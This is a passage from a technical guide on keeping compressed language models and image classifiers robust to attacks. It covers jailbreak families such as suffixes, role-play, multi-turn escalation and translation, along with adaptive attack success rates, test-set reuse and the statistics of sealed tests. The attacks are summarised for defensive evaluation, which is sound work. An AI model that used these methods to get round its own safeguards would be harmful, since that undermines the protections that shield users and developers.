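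Resistance also depends on what the model learns to recognize. Learning to spot GCG's odd suffixes does little against reworded requests, as MART showed. ACT may transfer better because it ties the disguised request to the plain one before the model starts to reason. To test this, Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's reasoning with reasoning that already contained a decision to comply. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the five models trained with BCT complied most of the time.

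For image classifiers, the size of the perturbation matters as well, because it can alter which pruned network is the most robust.

Even a good adaptive test gives only a lower bound on the danger, just as PGD gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. On a selected subset of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. The hundreds of contestants had more chances than one search, but they also found attacks that the search had missed. Success also depends on what the attacker knows. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

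The number of attempts can matter as much as the attack method. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.1\%$, that is 4% after 40 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests are much harder than others, but a model that looks safe when tested with a few attempts can still fail after many more.

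## Choosing settings, reusing tests and deciding when to stop

Over several rounds, a developer may compare dozens of builds on the same attacks. Even if the results never enter the training data, they influence which settings the developer chooses, so the settings can come to fit the tests. To limit this, the developer decides before the first round which attacks may influence which decisions.

### The cycle as an algorithm

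The inputs are the original model, a threat model, a computing budget, and limits on size, speed, accuracy, attack success and over-refusal. The developer also needs separate attacks for training, for choosing settings and for a final test. The final test stays sealed until a build is ready for it, and it is worth preparing a spare in case that build fails. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. Attack the original and measure its accuracy and over-refusal, to get a baseline.
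2. Make several candidate builds with different settings. Discard any that are too large or too slow, or that no longer write coherent text, before spending computation on attacks.
3. Attack each remaining build with the attacks reserved for choosing settings, and let them adapt to that build.
4. Compare the failures with the original's and look for their cause.
5. Replay old attacks that earlier builds resisted.
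6. If the best candidate beats the current base by more than a margin fixed in advance, and passes the replay, make it the new base. Otherwise, return to the old base.
7. If the base misses any limit, change the settings that step 4 pointed to and go back to step 2.
8. If the base meets every limit, open a sealed test. Release the build if it passes. If it fails, restore the previous base, move the opened attacks into the other two collections, and go back to step 2.

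The base is the last good build, the one from which the next round starts. It need not be good enough to release.

Step 4 determines whether the next round is useful, because different causes need different changes.

| Observation | Likely cause | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| The build fails where the original and an 8-bit build resist | Rounding or pruning | More bits, less sparsity, or another method or calibration sample |
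| The build and the original both fail | A weakness of the original | Training, since extra bits won't help |
| Attacks transferred from the original do more damage than direct ones | The direct attack isn't working | Repair the attack and leave the settings alone |
| The build resists an attack on training requests but not on new ones | Overfitting to the examples | More varied examples, or earlier stopping |
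| Attack success falls but harmless refusals rise | A general tendency to refuse | More harmless examples in training |

Several causes can be present at once, but if the developer changes both the calibration data and the training attacks in the same round, the results won't show which change helped.

### Several limits at once

One way to state the problem is to minimize attack success and treat everything else as a limit. With $s$ for the settings and $A_f(s)$ for the success rate of attack family $f$,

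$$\min_s\; \max_f\; A_f(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{aligned} &\text{size}(s) \le S, \quad \text{delay}(s) \le D,\\ &\text{accuracy}(s) \ge a, \quad \text{over-refusal}(s) \le r. \end{aligned}$$

If the developer uses the maximum rate rather than the average, a build can't make up for failing against one family by doing very well against another.

A developer who doesn't know the limits in advance can look at the options on the Pareto frontier. A build is on the frontier if no other build is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) plots the frontier for llama.cpp formats of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comparing file size with average benchmark loss. Q4_K_S makes the file 70.83% smaller for a loss of about 0.43%, and Q3_K_L makes it 73.14% smaller for a loss of about 0.99%. Both are on the frontier, so the choice between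 them depends on whether saving a few hundred more megabytes is worth the extra loss.

That frontier does not account for attacks. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer by reporting harmfulness ratings alongside its frontier of reasoning performance and memory. Combining quantization with pruning gave the best performance at every memory budget from 30% to 80% of the original. At 60%, the combination kept up to 90% of the original's reasoning performance, and its harmfulness rating stayed steady.

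Adding measures makes the frontier less selective. If 20 builds had random, unrelated scores, about 4 of them would be on the frontier with two measures and about 14 with five. Real measures are related, so the numbers will differ. Still, a developer who tracks five measures usually needs firm limits to narrow the choice.

### Automated searches over bits and sparsity

Giving each layer its own bit width creates too many combinations to test. Yang, Zhao and colleagues note in *ARQ* (2024) that a model with $L$ layers has $N^{2L}$ combinations if the weights and activations of each layer can each take $N$ possible widths. For 20 layers and 7 widths, that is about $6 \times 10^{33}$.

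A common shortcut estimates the damage $E_l(b)$ from storing layer $l$ with $b$ bits, then solves

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L} \sum_{l} E_l(b_l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{l} n_l\, b_l \le B,$$

where $n_l$ is the number of weights in the layer and $B$ is the total number of bits available. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) describes this as a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which the solver picks exactly one option for every layer. Developers have used genetic algorithms, mathematical solvers, reinforcement learning and gradient-based searches for it.

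The settings a search picks are only as good as its damage estimates. In *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026), mixed widths averaging 3 bits beat a uniform 3-bit build of Mistral-7B. On GPT-2, a much smaller model, they did worse, with a perplexity of 86.36 compared with 38.35 for the uniform build. When the average must be exactly 3, any block above 3 bits forces another down to 2, and a single 2-bit block did more harm than the extra bits elsewhere could repair. A search should therefore include the uniform build among its candidates.

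*EvoPress* (2024) tests whole models instead of adding up estimates. It first compresses each layer separately at several levels so that it can assemble candidates quickly. It then makes variants of the best model so far by compressing one layer more and another less, which keeps the total size fixed. The best variant becomes the next starting point. The same procedure works for choosing sparsity levels, which *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* learns using gradients instead.

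A developer could replace the quality score in such a search with attack success. Each comparison would then take far more computation and be noisier, so the search would more often keep a variant that scored well by chance.

### A search that includes robustness

Yang and colleagues put robustness directly into a search over bit widths for image classifiers. They use certified robustness, which is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise of size $\sigma$, and returns the most common label. If the correct label's probability under this noise is at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, no change shorter than

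$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius $R$ is 0.64 for $p = 90\%$ and 1.16 for $p = 99\%$. In practice the software estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

The search, ARQ, trains a reinforcement learning agent. In each episode:

1. The agent goes through the network and picks bit widths for each layer's weights and activations.
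2. If the network needs too much computation, the software lowers the widths from the last layer backwards until it fits.
3. The software quantizes the network and briefly fine-tunes it on noisy images.
4. It measures the average certified radius on 500 images. The agent's reward is that figure minus the original's.

The table gives average certified radii on ImageNet with $\sigma = 1$. All the quantized networks use about 1.5% of the original network's bit operations, a measure of computation that gives less weight to low-precision arithmetic.

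| Network | Original | ARQ | Best earlier mixed-width search | Fixed-width quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.846 | 0.774 | 0.712 | 0.757 |

ARQ did best on both networks. On MobileNetV2, every earlier mixed-width search did worse than using the same width throughout. Much of ARQ's benefit seems to come from what it measures rather than how long it searches. On a small CIFAR-10 network, ARQ reached a radius of 0.521 in 15 minutes and 0.530 in nearly three hours, while the best competitor reached 0.518 in 2.3 hours. For ResNet-50, the search took 72 hours.

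The certificate covers every change within the radius, no matter which attack finds it, so the search can't overfit to one attack algorithm, though it can still overfit to its images. Both the search and the final certification used 500 images, and if the two sets overlap, part of the gain may come from this overfitting. The classifier also has to process many noisy copies of each image, which offsets some of the savings from quantization. The certificate applies to small pixel changes, not to reworded prompts.

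*RoHNAS* (2022) searches over network designs for the Pareto frontier of robustness, energy, delay and memory. To save time, it trains each candidate only briefly before attacking it, then fully trains the candidates on the frontier and attacks them again. A hardening cycle can use the same two stages, with a short attack on every build, then a long one on those shortlisted. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) instead trains one network to stay robust across a small set of its compressed versions, which might reduce the number of rounds a developer needs.

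### Why the best score is too good

Suppose a developer makes 20 builds that attacks truly break 10% of the time and tests each with 300 prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{300}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}.$$

The smallest of 20 independent normal errors is on average 1.87 standard errors below zero. The best build will therefore measure about $10 - 1.87 \times 1.73 \approx 6.8\%$, but about 10% on a fresh test. The error comes from reporting the lowest of 20 results, not from a fault in any single measurement.

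Real builds differ, so choosing the best score does find better builds, but the improvement is smaller than it looks. If the true rates vary between builds by 1.7 points, the same as the measurement error, the best-scoring of 20 builds will have a measured rate of about 5.4% and a true rate of about 7.7%, and half of the apparent gain will be real.

Developers normally give all the builds the same prompts, which makes their errors similar. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two builds' errors and both have a true rate of $p$, their churn is $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$. Only the part of the error that differs between builds affects which one wins, so the best of 20 looks like

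$$10 - 1.87 \times 1.73 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

| Churn between builds | Correlation of errors | Apparent rate of the best build |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0 | 6.8% |
| 9% | 0.5 | 7.7% |
| 3.6% | 0.8 | 8.6% |

Testing all 20 builds on the same 300 prompts therefore makes the choice between them more reliable, as in other paired tests, but it doesn't make any single build's rate more precise. If the prompts happen to be easy to refuse, all 20 rates will be too low, and comparing the builds won't reveal it.

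In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured the similarity of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models from automated searches over training settings were also very similar. By accounting for this similarity, the researchers could guarantee accurate results for about four times as many models on the same test set.

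Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that it let some companies test many private versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, the best score rose steadily with the number of versions, but the paper gives two inconsistent figures for the increase, about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 for 20. It recommends limiting the number of private versions and publishing every score. A developer can similarly keep an internal record of every build tested, including abandoned ones.

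### When each choice depends on the last result

The calculation for 20 builds assumes that the developer made them all before seeing any results. For $k$ such builds and $n$ prompts, the chance that any measured rate is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The largest error therefore grows only as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. This worst-case guarantee is loose. Under this guarantee, keeping all 20 rates within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 8,400 prompts.

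In a cycle, each round's settings depend on earlier results, so the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ rather than $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. Going from 10 builds to 1,000 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by only 1.7. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simple example. Someone submits random answers to a yes-or-no test many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combination scores well above 50% on that test but averages exactly 50% on any other. A developer does a milder version of this by trying 30 settings that have no real effect and combining those that seemed to lower attack success.

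Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a more ordinary case in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They then selected attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

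### The reusable holdout

Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the developer learns from the holdout set. For a hardening cycle, let $v$ be a build's attack success rate on the visible prompts used for choosing settings, and $h$ its rate on hidden ones. Software holds the hidden prompts and answers each question with

$$a = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } |h - v| \text{ is below a slightly random threshold,} \\ h + \text{noise} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

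Suppose the threshold is about 4 percentage points. If a build's rate is 8% on the visible prompts and 9% on the hidden ones, the software returns 8%, and the developer learns only that the two are close. If the hidden rate is 16%, the software returns something like 15.6% and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the software stops returning rates.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers stay accurate even when the number of questions grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of the questions reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of questions that reveal overfitting can grow only with the square of the set's size.

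The theorem is of little direct use for a few hundred prompts. With its constants, 20 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one require about 4.5 million examples. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the constants to be used directly, and much looser settings were enough to prevent the overfitting in their simulation.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method is simpler. It reports a new score only when the score clearly beats the best one so far. If $r_t$ is the attack success rate of build $t$ and $\eta$ is the margin, the reported value is

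$$R_t = \begin{cases} r_t \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } r_t < R_{t-1} - \eta, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the margin is 2 points and the best reported rate is 12%. If a new build has a rate of 11.2%, the developer still sees 12% and can't tell whether the build was slightly better or much worse. For a build at 9.4%, the developer sees 10%. The reported rate can improve only a limited number of times, so the developer can't accumulate many small gains that are due to chance in the test set.

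A second version sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference between the new build and the best one. With 300 prompts and a churn of 9%, the margin is about 1.7 points, or just over 5 prompts. This test is lenient, since a build with no real advantage would pass about one time in six.

Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. With 20 builds and 300 prompts, this expression is 0.31, so it gives no useful guarantee for a set that small. But in their simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, the majority-vote trick badly distorted an ordinary leaderboard and barely affected the Ladder. On 1,785 submissions to a real competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary method, so the protection did little harm.

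The margin in step 6 of the cycle is a version of the Ladder. It can fail if several teams each keep their own best score on the same hidden set, because the amount of data needed then grows with the number of teams. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows this for participants with several accounts. Reading the individual failures is worse, because a list of 30 successful attacks contains far more information than a success rate of 10%. Step 4 requires the developer to read them, so the developer needs one set of attacks to study and another to measure with.

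### Evidence from rebuilt image tests

These results describe what can go wrong, and on the best-known image benchmarks it mostly hasn't. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning models on the old sets for almost ten years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. For CIFAR-10 the relationship was close to

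$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7\%.$$

A model that scores 93% on the old test set would score about 84.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 97% would score about 91.2%, so the 4-point lead grows to nearly 7. If the better model had got ahead by fitting the old test images, its lead should have shrunk.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they selected ImageNet images in three different ways, average accuracy varied by 14 points. They can't rule out a form of overfitting that affects every model about equally, but their results are good evidence that reusing a test set doesn't have to ruin comparisons between models.

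There are several reasons to expect less from a set of attacks:

- The original benchmarks have tens of thousands of test images, while many attack sets have a few hundred requests.
- Recht and colleagues suggest that test reuse did little harm partly because the models were so alike, having learned from the same training images. A hardening cycle adds the failures it finds to the training data, so the models change exactly where the developer has been testing.
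- The new images came from the same sources as the old ones. New attacks come from people looking for whatever the old tests missed. Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will inevitably differ from a fixed set, so success on the set gives false confidence.
- The rankings concern ordinary images. Recht and colleagues included one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and it followed the same line, but they measured its ordinary accuracy, not its accuracy under attack.

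It is therefore fairly safe to compare a few similar builds on a large set of requests, but developers should be much more careful about claiming that the best-scoring build resists attacks in general.

### Separating the attacks

A random split of the requests would miss a build that has only learned to recognize one attack. The developer has to split by attack family too, as in this example for a language model:

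| Use | Requests | Attack families | What the developer may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Group A | Added strings, role-play templates | Everything |
| Choosing settings | Group B | Prompts rewritten by an attacker model | Everything, but not for training |
| Final test | Group C | Rewritten prompts, and a family not used before | The result, once |

The final test includes a familiar attack as well as the new family so that the developer can tell from a failure what to change. If the build fails against the familiar attack, the settings are probably fitted too closely to the requests in group B. If it fails only against the new family, its resistance doesn't carry over to those attacks.

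Closely related attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, belong on the same side of the split between training and final testing, as do reworded copies of one harmful request. For a classifier trained with PGD, AutoAttack is a stronger test but not a separate family, since it includes versions of PGD. An attack that masks part of the image would count as a separate family. If a model judges the replies during training, a different judge should score the final test.

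All the attacks still have to be adapted to the build, so the choice of requests and methods stays sealed rather than a list of finished prompts.

People are good final testers because they can invent attacks that no program in the cycle uses. OpenAI acknowledges that humans may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test with human attackers for GPT-5-Mini, after it was trained to follow trusted instructions over untrusted ones. In it, 127 people competed for bounties by attacking the original and retrained models and refining their attempts. They succeeded 36.2% of the time against the original, 11.7% against the retrained model, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked its output. The tasks were of the same types as in the training dataset, so the test didn't cover new kinds of situation.

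### Replaying old failures

A new build can resist more attacks overall than its predecessor and still fail against some that its predecessor resisted. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) calls these losses robustness negative flips. Suppose the old classifier resists attacks on 500 of 1,000 images and the new one on 540. The new one may have gained protection on 70 images and lost it on 30. Robust accuracy would then have risen by 4 percentage points, but 3% of the images would be newly vulnerable.

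Replaying stored attack images finds only some of these losses. Angioni and colleagues count an image as lost if no attack on it succeeded against the old model but a newly optimized attack succeeds against the new one. The developer therefore needs to store the original requests or images as well as the finished attacks, and to rerun the attack search on the new build.

Their training method tries to prevent the losses. It starts from a more robust model $f_{\text{src}}$ that is meant to replace the old model $f_{\text{old}}$, and trains on attacked images $x'$ with the loss

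$$\gamma\, \mathcal{L}(y, f(x')) + \alpha \left\lVert f(x') - f_{\text{src}}(x') \right\rVert^2 + \beta\, \mathbb{1}\!\left[f_{\text{old}} \text{ is right on } x'\right] \left\lVert f(x') - f_{\text{old}}(x') \right\rVert^2,$$

leaving out a factor of one half on the squared terms. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1. The $\alpha$ term preserves the new model's behaviour in general, and the $\beta$ term preserves the old model's wherever the old model resisted. In their experiments on image classifiers, it reduced the losses more than competing methods did.

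For language models, a few losses are unavoidable, since labels flip even when compression has no net effect. Developers can sensibly allow a small share of flips, rerun each one several times, and reject the build if the losses persist or involve the most harmful requests. Because developers keep fixing the failures they find in the replay, a good result on it shows only that the build hasn't regressed.

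Returning to an earlier build is also a remedy for what *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls overtuning. This happens when a search discards the best setting it has found for one that scores better on validation data but is actually worse. A developer can go back only if the old build still exists, along with its settings, calibration data and software versions.

### Stopping and reopening

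A developer who stops as soon as the results look right, as Tava did in part, will tend to stop at a lucky moment. The rules for stopping should be in writing before the first round:

- Stop and release when a build meets every limit and passes a sealed test.
- Stop without a release after, say, two rounds in a row with no improvement larger than the margin.
- Stop without a release when the budget or the sealed tests run out.

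In the last two cases, users keep the previous release, or the developer makes a more basic change, such as using a larger build or restricting what the system around the model can do.

The pass mark for the sealed test has to be stricter than the limit itself. Suppose the true attack success rate must be below 10% and the test has 300 requests. A build with a true rate of exactly 10% would have slightly less than a 5% chance of allowing 21 or fewer successful attacks, so 21 (7.0%) is a reasonable mark for a single test. With two sealed tests, a bad build has two chances to pass by luck. Limiting that chance to 2.5% per test lowers the mark to 19 (6.3%). A build with a true rate of 5% will meet that mark about 88% of the time, but one with a true rate of 7% will meet it less than 40% of the time, so the developer needs to aim well below the limit.

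Passing doesn't settle the matter permanently. The developer should reopen the cycle, with a new sealed test, if:

- anyone changes the weights, the compression format or the software that runs the build;
- a new family of attacks appears, or a user succeeds with an attack that the tests missed;
- the model gains a tool, a language or a group of users that gives attackers new opportunities.

### Three rounds with an invented build

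This example and its numbers are invented. A company wants to run a 4-bit build of a chat model with 7 billion weights on its own servers. Users can send prompts but can't access the weights. The company splits its attacks as in the example table and prepares two sealed tests, each with 300 new requests. It also uses 300 requests to choose settings.

| Measure | Pass mark | Original | First build | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
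|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (GB) | at most 4.3 | 14.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy | at least 66% | 68.0% | 66.9% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 66.3% |
| Over-refusal | at most 8% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| Attack success, choosing settings | at most 6.3% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 16.0% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Sealed test, familiar attack | at most 6.3% | – | – | – | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Sealed test, new family | at most 6.3% | – | – | – | 21.0% | 5.3% |

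In round 1, attacks succeed against the first build 28.0% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the original and 15.3% for an 8-bit build, so rounding to 4 bits probably caused the difference. The developer tries several candidates, and the best stores the most sensitive 5% of the weights at 8 bits. This adds 0.2 gigabytes and lowers attack success to 16.0%. That build becomes the new base. Adding more bits can't help much now, because most of the remaining failures also occur in the original.

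In round 2, the developer freezes the quantized weights and trains 12 adapters against added strings and role-play templates, using different mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. The best adapter reaches 5.3% on the prompts for choosing settings. It passes the replay and meets every limit, so the developer opens the first sealed test.

The familiar attack succeeds on 6.3% of the new requests, up from 5.3%. That rise is about what to expect after picking the best of 12 similar builds, and the result just passes. The new family of attacks, conversations that begin innocently and escalate over several turns, succeeds 21.0% of the time. It succeeds 24.0% of the time on the original, so the training has hardly helped against it. A company that had looked only at the familiar attack's score would have released this build and reported that hardening had cut attack success from 28.0% to 5.3%.

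**Round 3.** The developer goes back to the base from round 1 and splits the opened conversations by request, using half for training and half for choosing settings. A new adapter, trained on the wider mixture, does slightly worse than the last one against rewritten prompts (5.7%) but resists most of the conversations it hasn't seen. In the replay, 4 of 250 attacks that the round 2 build resisted now work. When the developer reruns those 4, only 2 work again, and neither involves the most harmful requests, so the build passes.

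The second sealed test uses another new family of attacks, harmful requests translated into languages that no earlier attack used. These succeed 5.3% of the time and the familiar attack succeeds 6.0% of the time, so the company releases the build. It can claim that the true rate is probably below 10% for those two kinds of attack, at the number of attempts it tested. Both sealed tests are now used up, so when a server software update later changes how the software rounds activations, the company has to write a third test before it can test the build again.
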